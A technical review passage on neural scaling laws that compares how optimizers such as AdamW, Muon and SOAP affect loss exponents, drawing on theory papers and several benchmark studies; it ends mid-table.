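**Training time.** A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. To express near-certainty, the logits must be far apart. Let β be their spread. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive the time exponent as follows:

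- Once β is large, nearly all the remaining loss comes from inputs on which the top two logits almost tie. The share of such inputs shrinks as 1/β, and so does the loss.
- The gradient that pushes β upward is the slope of this curve, so it shrinks as 1/β².
- Under gradient descent, β therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/β². This makes β³ proportional to training time τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

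The law holds while the model's predictions are sharp but still much less sharp than the target distribution. Its main support comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary, their fits to four of these models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. After they subtracted the loss at which each model would level off, the curves for different sizes coincided.

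The logits fit the theory less well, because their spread stopped growing partway through Pythia's training while the loss kept falling with the same exponent. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to rotation of the weights, but have only a heuristic argument that rotation should also give an exponent of 1/3. They also assume that Adam follows the gradient on average, because their experiments agreed with that assumption. They note that an optimizer that outperforms gradient descent might scale faster, so their derivation leaves open whether the optimizer can change the exponent.

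**Width.** A transformer of width m represents tokens and concepts as m-dimensional vectors. It represents many more of them than it has dimensions, so the vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many unit vectors spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. This overlap causes errors, so the loss also falls as 1/m. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found this 1/m scaling in a toy model for a wide range of feature frequencies. Across four families of language models, they fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

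When the toy model represented only the most frequent features, however, its loss equalled the total frequency of the features it ignored, so the exponent again depended on the data. Liu and colleagues switched between the two regimes by changing the weight decay. Even in this theory, then, a training setting can change an exponent, though it is the exponent for width.

**Depth.** Liu and Gore draw on earlier work that found most transformer layers make small, similar corrections. The layers' errors then average out like those of independent measurements, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

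Together, the mechanisms give

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so at the best ratio of width to depth the two middle terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3). If developers tune the learning rate and batch size so that τ is proportional to the number of tokens, the first term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). The compute exponent is then 1/6, or 0.167, which is between the 0.154 of the original Chinchilla fit and the 0.178 of the refit. An optimizer that needs half the tokens to reach the same data term would halve the compute needed to reach any given loss.

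Most of the fits in the position paper fix the exponents in advance, so they show that the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer (another published family of scaling runs) models are compatible with these exponents, but not that other values fit worse. The Chinchilla refit left the exponents free, and both came within two standard errors of 1/3. The evidence for width and depth in Pythia is limited, as Liu and Gore acknowledge, because it rests on three constants fitted to six models. None of these fits compares optimizers, but Liu and Gore cite a study in which Muon gave a constant-factor speedup over Adam with a similar exponent.

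### What would lead to better exponents

Liu and Gore borrow the term "universality class" from physics for a group of models with the same exponents. They expect mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and looped transformers, which reuse their layers, to stay in the present class and change only the coefficients. This agrees with early evidence that different architectures share a slope. They don't say how to reach a better class, but hope that studying the present one will reveal its boundaries.

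Liu and colleagues propose an output layer that uses a hierarchy of tokens, so that the model never has to produce a distribution over the whole vocabulary. The one-third law could then stop applying. They also hope for optimizers that are good at rotating weights.

The exponents could also rise if successive layers approximated one smooth, continuous transformation. The depth term would then fall as ℓ^(−3) instead of ℓ^(−1). With the width and data exponents unchanged, the parameter exponent would rise from 1/3 to 3/7, and the compute exponent from 0.167 to 0.188. Over a millionfold increase in compute, reducible loss would fall 13-fold instead of 10-fold.

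### Seven optimizers on one softmax layer

*Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) tests optimizers that do not simply follow the gradient. Liu and Gore are two of its four authors, so this is not an independent check. The model is a single softmax layer that sorts random 32-dimensional inputs into 128 classes, a stand-in for the output layer of a language model. A fixed "teacher" layer supplies the correct class, and a "student" layer of the same shape learns from a fresh batch at every step. The labels are certain, so the student can always lower its loss by increasing the overall size of its weights. This size plays the role of β.

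They trained the student with SGD, Adam, three methods intermediate between those two, Muon, and sign descent with momentum. For each optimizer, they tried 16 learning rates and 8 batch sizes, with 10,000 steps per run.

With SGD, the loss fell roughly as t^(−0.34) at every learning rate shown, where t is the number of steps. Adam's loss curves bent, and no single exponent described them. Lee and colleagues explain the bend by dividing the loss into two parts. The radial loss is the loss that would remain if the student's weights had exactly the right direction but were still too small. The tangential loss is the extra loss from a slightly wrong direction, which noise from small batches sustains. Under SGD, the radial loss fell with an exponent of 0.35 and the tangential loss with an exponent of 0.33. Under Adam, the radial loss fell faster, with an exponent of 0.48, while the tangential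 loss hardly fell, with an exponent of 0.08.

With the learning rate and batch size retuned for each data budget D, the lowest loss fell as D^(−0.341) for both optimizers.

The explanation needs only three relations. Let s be the effective step size per example, which is the learning rate adjusted for batch size and for whatever rescaling the optimizer applies:

- The radial loss is proportional to 1/β.
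- The tangential loss is proportional to s/β, because larger steps let in more noise.
- Each example increases β by an amount proportional to s/β².

A larger s makes the weights grow faster but worsens their direction. The best compromise is to end every run at the same s, whatever the budget, with about a third of the loss in the tangential part. Then β³ is proportional to D, both parts of the loss fall as D^(−1/3), and the optimizer affects only the constant.

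With SGD, s stays the same throughout a run, so one learning rate is best for every budget and each training curve follows the one-third law. With Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, s rises during the run because the gradients shrink as the predictions sharpen. The weights grow quickly, but the rising s also keeps their direction noisy, and this noise eventually dominates the loss. A longer run therefore needs a lower learning rate to end at the right s. Each Adam curve comes closest to the one-third line near the budget that suits its learning rate and lies above it elsewhere. Adam can thus make faster progress per step while learning at most a constant factor more from a given number of examples.

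| Optimizer | Best learning rate | Tuned loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | D^(−0.01) | D^(−0.341) |
| Adam | D^(−0.25) | D^(−0.341) |
| Muon | D^(−0.21) | D^(−0.332) |
| Sign descent | D^(−0.21) | D^(−0.315) |

The three intermediate methods gave exponents between 0.333 and 0.337. Sign descent is a partial exception, with an exponent of 0.19 at a fixed batch size of 64. Its exponent came close to 1/3 only when the batch size could grow with the budget.

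The theory also predicts that, for any optimizer, twice the radial exponent plus the tangential exponent equals 1. The measured sums were 1.03 for SGD and 1.04 for Adam. The theory does not predict the individual exponents well. For an idealized form of Adam, it gives a radial exponent of 0.40 and a tangential exponent of 0.20, and Lee and colleagues have no explanation for why the measured values differ.

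Constant factors in this model can be large. Learning-rate schedules that lower the rate towards the end of training cut the loss by 30–60%, which at an exponent of 1/3 is equivalent to using about 3 to 16 times as much data. The exponent stayed within 0.03 of 1/3 as long as the peak learning rate was at most 2.5 times the best constant rate. The exponent could increase only if the schedule ended at zero and the peak could grow without limit, but such growth would make a large network unstable.

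Different data could also change the exponent. If examples became steadily rarer as the gap between their top two classes shrank toward zero, the data exponent could rise to 1/2, but it would do so for every optimizer.

It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. The toy model uses no weight decay and has no hidden layers, the part of a network that Muon was designed to optimize, according to its original description. Comparisons with real training runs are mixed. In the toy model, Muon's best learning rate rose with batch size almost exactly as it does in language models, with an exponent of 0.570 against 0.558, but it fell with the data budget more slowly than the D^(−0.32) reported for language models.

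The result also complicates the Pythia evidence. The Pythia models were trained with Adam, and their individual training curves followed the one-third law, but in the toy model Adam's training curves depart from that law.

### Where the theories conflict

These results and the preconditioning models agree that an optimizer can change how fast the loss falls per step. They don't conflict over model size either, because the optimizer also makes no difference in the quadratic models once training is complete. Ramani and Jain's size exponents differed only because training stopped early.

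The contradiction is about the exponent with which the loss falls as training examples increase, when settings are tuned separately for each budget. Ferbach and colleagues' dimension-adapted momentum improves this exponent even with small batches, provided p is above 1. None of the seven optimizers improves it in the softmax model.

The two models differ in what makes learning slow. On a quadratic, a flat direction keeps the same curvature, so an optimizer can build up speed along it. With softmax and cross-entropy, the whole loss surface flattens as predictions sharpen, and larger steps bring more noise. Lee and colleagues also tried inputs with a power-law spectrum, the property that gives preconditioners their advantage on a quadratic. The tuned exponent was still 1/3, but the model reached it only at larger budgets when the spectrum was steep. Optimizers might therefore show different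 slopes over the range of a typical experiment and the same slope at larger budgets.

They did not test dimension-adapted momentum. Its effective step size grows as t^(1−1/p), which has no limit when p is above 1. This resembles the unbounded learning rates that gave steeper curves in their experiments. The disagreement may therefore depend on whether a deep network can remain stable while its effective steps keep growing.

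An experiment on transformers could separate the two accounts. Researchers would train a model of one size with AdamW and with Muon over a hundredfold range of token budgets, retuning the learning rate and batch size for each optimizer at each budget. They would then calculate the ratio of the tokens AdamW needs to the tokens Muon needs to reach the same loss. If the data exponent is fixed, this ratio should stay constant. If Muon's exponent is 10% higher, the ratio should grow about 1.6-fold over the range. If Muon's exponent is 29% higher, matching the gain from dimension-adapted momentum at p = 1.4, the ratio should grow about 3.7-fold.

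The retuning is essential because, in the toy model, a researcher who kept Adam's learning rate fixed while increasing the budget would see Adam's curve flatten and could wrongly conclude that Adam has a worse data exponent than SGD.

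## Optimizer benchmarks across model sizes

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on transformers of four sizes, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. This is close to an experiment that could show whether optimizers change the scaling exponent or only the constant factor. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and SOAP beat AdamW, but their reported speedup fell from 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, the matrix-based optimizers would have a worse scaling exponent than AdamW.

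In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the same widths and depths and found a steady speedup of about 1.4x. The disagreement is largely about how to choose settings for models too large to tune directly.

### Tuning eleven optimizers

Wen and colleagues train models with the Llama 2 design and about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. All have 32 layers, with widths from 512 to 1,536. The training data combine web text, code and mathematics, and the researchers measure performance by the loss on a separate collection of English web text. Training at 1x Chinchilla uses 20 tokens per parameter, and training at 8x uses 160.

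Of the ten optimizers compared with AdamW, four are matrix-based (Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion). NAdamW, MARS and Cautious are variants of AdamW designed to reduce the noise in its updates. NAdamW uses Nesterov momentum for this. Lion and Adam-mini are designed to use less memory, and Sophia estimates the curvature for each weight.

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Wen and colleagues tuned them in three phases:

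- For 130M, 300M and 520M models at 1x, and for the 130M model at 2x, 4x and 8x, they varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated the process until nothing helped.
- Some hyperparameters had a single value that came within 0.0064 nats of the best loss in all six settings. They fixed those and retuned only the others for the 300M and 520M models at 2x, 4x and 8x. AdamW had four left to retune (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), whereas Muon had only its learning rate.
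- They fitted a formula that predicts the best value of each remaining hyperparameter from model size and token count, and used its predictions for the 1.2B models. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2B and 1x. The predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best result.

To calculate a speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size as a constant plus a power of the number of tokens. They then used the fit to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. Because the two models are the same size, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of training compute, apart from optimizer overhead.

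They compared losses only at the end of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and as it falls, the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once, so an earlier comparison may rank the optimizers incorrectly.

### Weak baselines

The papers that introduced these optimizers mostly claimed larger gains. Wen and colleagues list claims of 1.4x for SOAP, 2x for Sophia, Muon and MARS, and 3x for Dion, a relative of Muon. Several of these papers took their AdamW baseline from the published GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, enough to account for an entire 2x claim. Against the AdamW baseline that Wen and colleagues tuned, no other optimizer gained much more than 1.4x. The SOAP paper, which had tuned its baseline separately, made the claim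 closest to their measurements.

Giving every optimizer the same hyperparameters can make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay coefficient was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap one of them.

A weak baseline can also create a false trend with scale. AdamW's best learning rate at 1x fell from 0.008 for the 130M model to 0.002 for the 1.2B model. A fixed rate of 0.0006 would be about 13 times too low for the small model but only about 3 times too low for the large one. The baseline would get closer to its best performance as models grew, so a competing optimizer's advantage would appear to shrink even if it were constant. The same false trend can appear when the baseline is well tuned but the competing optimizer uses settings chosen on small models that work poorly on large ones.

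### Speedups by model size and amount of data

The reported speedups of 1.4x and 1.1x need careful interpretation because speedup also depends on the tokens-per-parameter ratio. Wen and colleagues report the 1.1x figure for the 1.2B model at 8x the Chinchilla ratio. The table shows Muon's speedup for every combination of model size and ratio, calculated by applying their method to the final losses in their appendix.

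| Parameters | 1x Chinchilla | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| 300M | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 520M | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 1.2B | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

A change of 0.003 nats in a single loss would move the 130M entry at 1x by about 1.5% and the 1.2B entry at 8x by about 7%.

The speedup falls with model size at every ratio, so comparing different ratios does not explain the decline. The decline is slower at 1x, where the 1.2B model still has a speedup of about 1.18.

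Muon's speedup over AdamW did not grow with more data. For the 130M model, AdamW needed 1.32 to 1.41 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss across an eightfold range of data, whereas a data exponent 10% higher than AdamW's would have raised that ratio about 1.23-fold. This favours the theories in which the optimizer changes only the coefficient of the data term. A decisive test would need a hundredfold range of data, but the 130M model was also the one tuned most thoroughly at each budget.

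Wen and colleagues write that the speedups of the leading matrix-based optimizers grow with the amount of data. Their losses support this for SOAP and Kron, whose speedups at 130M rose from about 1.2 at 1x to about 1.4 at 8x. That would correspond to a data exponent 5% to 7% higher than AdamW's. However, SOAP, Kron and Muon ended within 0.002 nats of one another at 8x for the 130M, 300M and 520M models, so the evidence that SOAP and Kron overtake Muon is weak. The main text also ranks NAdamW above Muon for the 130M model at 16x, but the appendix lists a second Muon run, with half the learning rate, that beat NAdamW by 0.008 nats and came within 0.001 of SOAP.

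None of these results shows gains as large as the quadratic models allow. In the example with p = 2, a preconditioner with r = ½ had a compute exponent 1.5 times that of gradient descent. If Muon's exponent were likewise 1.5 times AdamW's, its gain would have grown about ninefold between the smallest and the largest of these models.

At 1.2B and 8x, Muon beat AdamW by 0.004 nats, and NAdamW, which needs no matrix operations, beat it by 0.003. AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks, and Muon averaged 66.98. A 10% token saving is also about equal to the extra time per step that earlier studies measured for matrix-based optimizers.

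### Extrapolating the decline

If Muon's speedup over AdamW follows a power law through 1.4x at 130 million parameters and 1.1x at 1.2 billion, it falls as about N^(−0.11). It would reach 1x near 3 billion parameters, and AdamW would be the better optimizer for larger models. At a fixed tokens-per-parameter ratio, compute grows as N², so the speedup would fall as about C^(−0.054). By the formula for the compute-equivalent gain, Muon's compute exponent would then be about 5% lower than AdamW's, for example 0.146 instead of 0.154.

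The crossing point depends heavily on which data are used. The 8x column of the table also gives a crossing near 3 billion parameters, but the 1x column gives a decline of N^(−0.08) and a crossing near 10 billion.

Wen and colleagues extrapolated in a different way, by fitting a separate Chinchilla law to the 16 losses for each optimizer:

| Optimizer | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Irreducible loss | Typical error of the fit |
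|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.732 | 0.003 |
| Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.806 | 0.005 |

The paper reports that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1x. Its formulas give 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. This difference of 0.002 nats is smaller than either fit's typical error even within the range of the data.

These fits give AdamW and Muon practically equal compute exponents, αβ/(α+β), of 0.100 and 0.098. AdamW has the lower loss at large scale in this extrapolation because Muon's fitted irreducible loss is 0.074 nats higher. If irreducible loss is a property of the text, it should be the same for both optimizers, and the gap is an artefact of fitting five parameters to 16 runs. Muon's lower data exponent is doubtful for the same reason, and the direct comparison at 130M does not show its advantage shrinking as the data increase.

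The speedup could also level off above 1x. The formula 1.05 + 0.36·(N/130M)^(−0.4) fits the 1x column as well as the power law does, with no error above about 0.04. At 70 billion parameters, it predicts a speedup of 1.08, while the power law predicts 0.86. Four model sizes are too few to distinguish the two formulas. If the speedup does level off, the two optimizers would have the same scaling exponent at large model sizes.

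The trend with size may also reflect the shape of the networks rather than their parameter count. Every model has 32 layers, so the larger ones are wider but no deeper, and the ratio of width to depth triples from 16 to 48. If Muon's advantage existed only in narrow, deep networks, it would appear to shrink with size. Developers usually increase depth as well as width, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

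Poor hyperparameters at 1.2B are another possible cause. For a 1.4x speedup at that size, Muon's loss would have had to be lower by about 0.017 nats at 1x, or 0.009 at 8x. Tuning errors can be that large. When Wen and colleagues halved AdamW's weight decay coefficient at 1.2B and 1x, its loss rose by 0.011. In deciding whether to leave a hyperparameter fixed, they allowed a loss difference of 0.0064, which is more than Muon's whole advantage at 8x. They checked the predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. The single run they list for SOAP at 1.2B and 1x probably had unsuitable settings, since it ended with a loss 0.035 nats higher than AdamW's, although SOAP was ahead at 2x, 4x and 8x.

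Tuning is a less convincing explanation for the decline among the smaller models. At 1x, Muon's speedup had already fallen from 1.41 at 130M to 1.30 at 520M, and both settings had a full hyperparameter search.

### A benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared a similar set of optimizers on standard transformers with 124 million to 720 million parameters. They trained about 2,900 models, including some that use only part of the network for each token. At 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, which both rescale the update to each weight separately, as AdamW does. AdEMAMix adds a second momentum average over a much longer period. MARS adjusts each gradient based on how much it has changed since the previous step.

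Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies directly contradict each other only on MARS, which Wen and colleagues found slower than Muon at every size and ratio they tested. They attribute the difference mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning at 124 million parameters with batches of 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce that noise.

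Semenov and colleagues' results for MARS conflict with this explanation. MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but improved greatly with larger ones, ranking second at 262,000 tokens. AdEMAMix and MARS also led at 720 million parameters, where the batch was a million tokens.

Tuning is the more plausible cause. Wen and colleagues point out that the 720M models used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. In their own searches at 520M, 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. They also tuned Muon's learning rate for the embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into vectors) separately, which improved its results.

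Semenov and colleagues also show that an optimizer's advantage can fade on longer runs if its hyperparameters are not retuned. For each model size, they tuned at roughly the Chinchilla amount of data and kept the same hyperparameters for longer runs. As the runs grew longer at 124 million parameters, AdamW caught up with SOAP and with a version of Muon that has weight decay throughout. When they retuned the optimizers for runs of 16.8 billion tokens, SOAP and Muon narrowed their gap to the leader, AdEMAMix, so some of their lost advantage on long runs was due to settings chosen for short ones.

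Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix needed a longer averaging period for longer runs, and raised it from about 1,000 steps to about 10,000. This resembles the dimension-adapted momentum of Ferbach and colleagues, whose averaging period lengthens during training. In theory, momentum of this kind can improve the scaling exponent for some spectra, so AdEMAMix might improve it too. A ranking by final loss cannot settle this, because a constant-factor advantage would also put AdEMAMix first at every budget.

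### Rules for scaling the learning rate and weight decay

Qiu and colleagues argue that inconsistent hyperparameters are probably the main reason studies disagree about matrix-based optimizers. Moonlight's developers, for example, had reported a steady 2x advantage for Muon between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tune each optimizer thoroughly on one small model and then adjust the learning rate and weight decay using rules based on the model's width, instead of fitting a formula to many searches.

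The learning-rate rule extends an existing method, the maximal update parameterization, usually written μP. It requires that one update change each output of a layer by an amount that does not depend on the width of the network. If the change shrinks with width, wide networks learn too slowly, and if it grows, training becomes unstable. The rule for each optimizer follows from the size of its updates:

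- Adam's updates have entries of about the same size at any width. A layer with d_in inputs adds up d_in of these entries for each output, and they tend to push in the same direction. The learning rate therefore has to fall as 1/d_in.
- Muon's updates have all their singular values equal to 1, so they neither stretch nor shrink an input by an amount that depends on width. The length of the input vector grows as √d_in and that of the output vector as √d_out, so the learning rate should be proportional to √(d_out/d_in). In the hidden layers, where both dimensions grow together, it stays constant.
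- SOAP, when it divides each weight matrix into blocks of fixed size, follows the same 1/d_in rule as Adam. So does the version of Shampoo that they used, which rescales each update to the size Adam's would have.

The theory behind μP assumes infinitely wide networks, and Qiu and colleagues found that it can fail at realistic widths. They trained small transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096. With some versions of Shampoo, the best learning rate kept rising with width even under μP. In the infinite-width theory, an update acts along only a few directions, but a matrix preconditioner spreads it over more and more directions as training proceeds. If the optimizer also fixes the update's overall size, the update ends up too weak in each direction in wide networks. Using fixed-size blocks largely removed the drift in the best learning rate, and so did rescaling each update so that its largest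 singular value had the right size.

Weight decay needs its own scaling rule. The best fraction by which to shrink the weights at each step fell roughly as 1/width for all the optimizers tested. In most software this fraction is the learning rate multiplied by a coefficient. Keeping the coefficient fixed happens to work for AdamW, because its learning rate already falls as 1/width. Muon's learning rate does not fall with width, so a fixed coefficient makes the weights shrink too fast in wide models.

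### The gain that persists

Qiu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the network shapes used by Wen and colleagues. They list the sizes as 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, apparently because they count the embedding and output layers. All models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At the smallest size, the tuned losses were 3.236 for AdamW, 3.178 for Muon and Shampoo, and 3.175 for SOAP.

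With both rules in place, all three matrix-based optimizers kept a speedup of about 1.4x up to the largest model. With a constant learning rate and weight decay, the speedup shrank rapidly. Using only one rule was better than using neither, but the speedup still shrank as models grew. When Muon's learning rate and weight decay were both scaled as 1/width, a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x. Settings that look reasonable can therefore produce a decline as steep as the one in the earlier benchmark.

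They also checked that their rules had not favoured Muon. For the larger models, they halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers. No change lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is about the difference between repeated runs with identical settings. Total loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so a 0.1% error in loss corresponds to about 2% of compute. Random variation between runs is therefore far too small to explain the difference between 1.2x and 1.4x.

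The two groups calculate speedups differently, but this does not explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues calculate how much compute AdamW would need if its model and data grew together, while Wen and colleagues hold the model fixed and add data. Applying Qiu and colleagues' method to Wen and colleagues' 1x losses gives speedups of about 1.5, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.2 for the four model sizes, close to those in the table above.

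The settings published by Wen and colleagues partly fit the weight decay explanation. Their best listed Muon runs used a learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 both for the 130M model at 16x and for the 1.2B model at 2x, 4x and 8x. Weight decay therefore shrank the weights by the same fraction per step in all four runs, although the larger model was three times as wide and a 1/width rule would have cut the shrinkage to a third. The runs also differed in batch size and length, so this evidence is only suggestive. Rerunning Muon at 1.2B with less weight decay would test the explanation directly.

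The reply covers only 20 tokens per parameter, so it doesn't test the earlier finding of a 1.1x speedup at 8x Chinchilla. It also doesn't explain why the speedup fell from 1.41x to 1.30x between 130M and 520M parameters, where Wen and colleagues had searched for the best settings directly. Differences in data and batch size may contribute. Qiu and colleagues used batches of 131,000 tokens throughout, which they expect to understate the advantage of matrix-based optimizers.

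Their experiments on splitting compute between parameters and data give a rough check on the constant gain. They looked for the best model size for AdamW and for Muon at three compute budgets, and the best overall ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon. If an optimizer only makes each token worth more by a fixed factor, and the parameter and data exponents are about equal, then AdamW's ratio divided by Muon's should match the compute gain. The result is 1.3, and the measured gain was about 1.4. When each optimizer uses its own best model size, the listed losses imply a gain of about 1.5x at the smallest budget and 1.4x at the largest, a difference that noise and interpolation error could produce.

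The individual optima are less consistent. AdamW's best ratio fell from 13.3 to 8.8 as the budget grew, while Muon's rose from 6.6 to 7.3, so the factor between them shrank from 2.0 to 1.2. This is weak evidence that Muon's data advantage is disappearing, because the loss changes very little near the best model size, which makes each optimum hard to locate. The compute gain is easier to measure and shows no comparable drop.

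A constant gain of 1.4x over this range still allows some difference in exponents. The models span a factor of about 50 in compute, so if the gains at the two ends differ by less than 10%, the two compute exponents differ by at most about 2.4%. Over another millionfold increase in compute, a difference of that size could raise a gain of 1.4x to about 1.9x or reduce it to 1.0x. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the gain for their largest Muon model by extrapolating AdamW's curve beyond its last point. They saw the best learning rate drift slowly downward, which suggests that their rules may break at larger scales.

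## Scaling laws fitted separately for each optimizer

Optimizer benchmarks measure a speedup at each model size, but three or four speedups are too few to extrapolate the trend to larger models. A more direct approach is to train models of many sizes with each optimizer, fit a scaling law to each set of losses, and compare the exponents. This works only if the exponents can be estimated precisely from the losses, which is rarely possible in the published studies.

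### Muon's twofold gain

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, compared AdamW and Muon while developing Moonlight, a language model from the company Moonshot AI. They trained Llama-style models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. Their fitted laws have no irreducible loss:

AdamW: L = 2.608·C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506·C^(−0.052)

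The chart of these laws in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* gives compute, C, in petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). The paper's main result is that Muon matches AdamW with about 52% of the training FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9.

The two exponents differ slightly, however, so the gain in these laws is not constant. In terms of Muon's budget, it is

C_AdamW/C_Muon = (2.608/2.506)^(1/0.054) · C^(0.052/0.054 − 1) = 2.09·C^(−0.037)

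The smallest runs used about 0.25 petaFLOP/s-days by the 6ND rule and the largest about 4.1, a 16-fold range over which Muon's gain over AdamW shrinks from 2.2 to 2.0. If the laws continued to hold, the gain would be 1.2 at 10^26 FLOP, and AdamW would overtake Muon near 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Wen and colleagues observed a change in ranking with scale for Sophia, which did worse than AdamW in small runs and slightly better in larger ones.

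Rounding alone makes this extrapolation unreliable. The paper gives the exponents to three decimal places, so the difference between them could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003. The gain at 10^26 FLOP could then be anywhere from just below 1 to 1.6.

The choice of hyperparameters could also have affected the slopes. Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW's hyperparameters and reused them for Muon, after rescaling Muon's updates to about the size of AdamW's. In earlier experiments, Muon's advantage shrank in larger runs until they added weight decay. Without it, some weights grew too large over a long run. Fitting a scaling law to the runs without weight decay would have given Muon a worse exponent.

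Liu and colleagues also trained a second copy of Moonlight with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens, when each had used about 46 times the compute of the largest run in the scaling study. The Muon copy scored much higher on mathematics and coding benchmarks, about the same on the general-knowledge test MMLU (60.4 against 60.2) and lower on the reasoning test BBH (43.2 against 45.3). This comparison doesn't show whether the scaling laws hold at this larger scale, because benchmark scores can't be converted into a compute gain without further runs and the learning rate had not finished falling in either copy.

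### How irreducible loss changes the trend

Whether Muon's gain shrinks or grows also depends on the irreducible loss, which these laws leave out. Suppose Muon has a constant gain of about 2, and both optimizers share an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats, the value Hoffmann and colleagues published. At any budget, Muon is closer to the irreducible loss, so its total loss falls more slowly on a log-log plot. A fit without irreducible loss would then give Muon an exponent of about 0.050 and AdamW 0.054, even though the optimizers differ only in their coefficients. Muon's published exponent of 0.052 is higher than the 0.050 expected in this case.

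The table shows the exponents and the gain recalculated for three possible values of E. Each value is subtracted from the losses that the two published laws give for the smallest and largest runs.

| Assumed E (nats) | AdamW's exponent | Muon's exponent | Gain, smallest run | Gain, largest run | Gain extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.24 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
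| 1.69 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

All three rows match the same losses at the ends of the range. The right value of E for Moonshot's data and tokenizer is unknown, so the fits support a gain of about 2 within the experiment but provide almost no evidence about the gain in a frontier run.

Assumptions about the irreducible loss E matter as much when there is only one optimizer. The AdamW losses in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) give an exponent of 0.044 if E is set to zero and 0.065 if E is fitted, at about 0.99. That difference is ten times the gap between Liu and colleagues' two exponents. A power law whose exponent changes partway gives 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale.

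*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted laws for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, again with the irreducible loss E set to zero because the runs did not provide enough data to estimate a nonzero value. All three exponents were close to 0.05, and the paper concludes that the better optimizers lower only the coefficient. This conclusion depends on setting E to zero. If E is large, equal slopes in total loss mean that the lower curve has a larger exponent in reducible loss, so its advantage grows with scale.

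### Separate fits for five optimizers

Volkova and colleagues tried to estimate E along with the other parameters of the scaling law. They trained over 250 models with AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and Scion, another optimizer that orthogonalizes its updates. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter. Half of the study used the design of OLMo-2, an open language model, and the other half used a LLaMA-style design with different training data. They tuned all hyperparameters on the 50-million-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate for each larger size.

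*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that when every run has the same tokens-per-parameter ratio and α and β are nearly equal, the data can determine only a combination of A and B. Liu and colleagues' runs were almost all at one ratio, so their fit could not have separated the two terms.

The separate fits were unstable even with four ratios. The table gives the fitted values and the size of each term for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is near the middle of the experiment.

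| Optimizer | α | A | Parameter term | β | B | Data term | E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 4,966 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1,084 | 0.13 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
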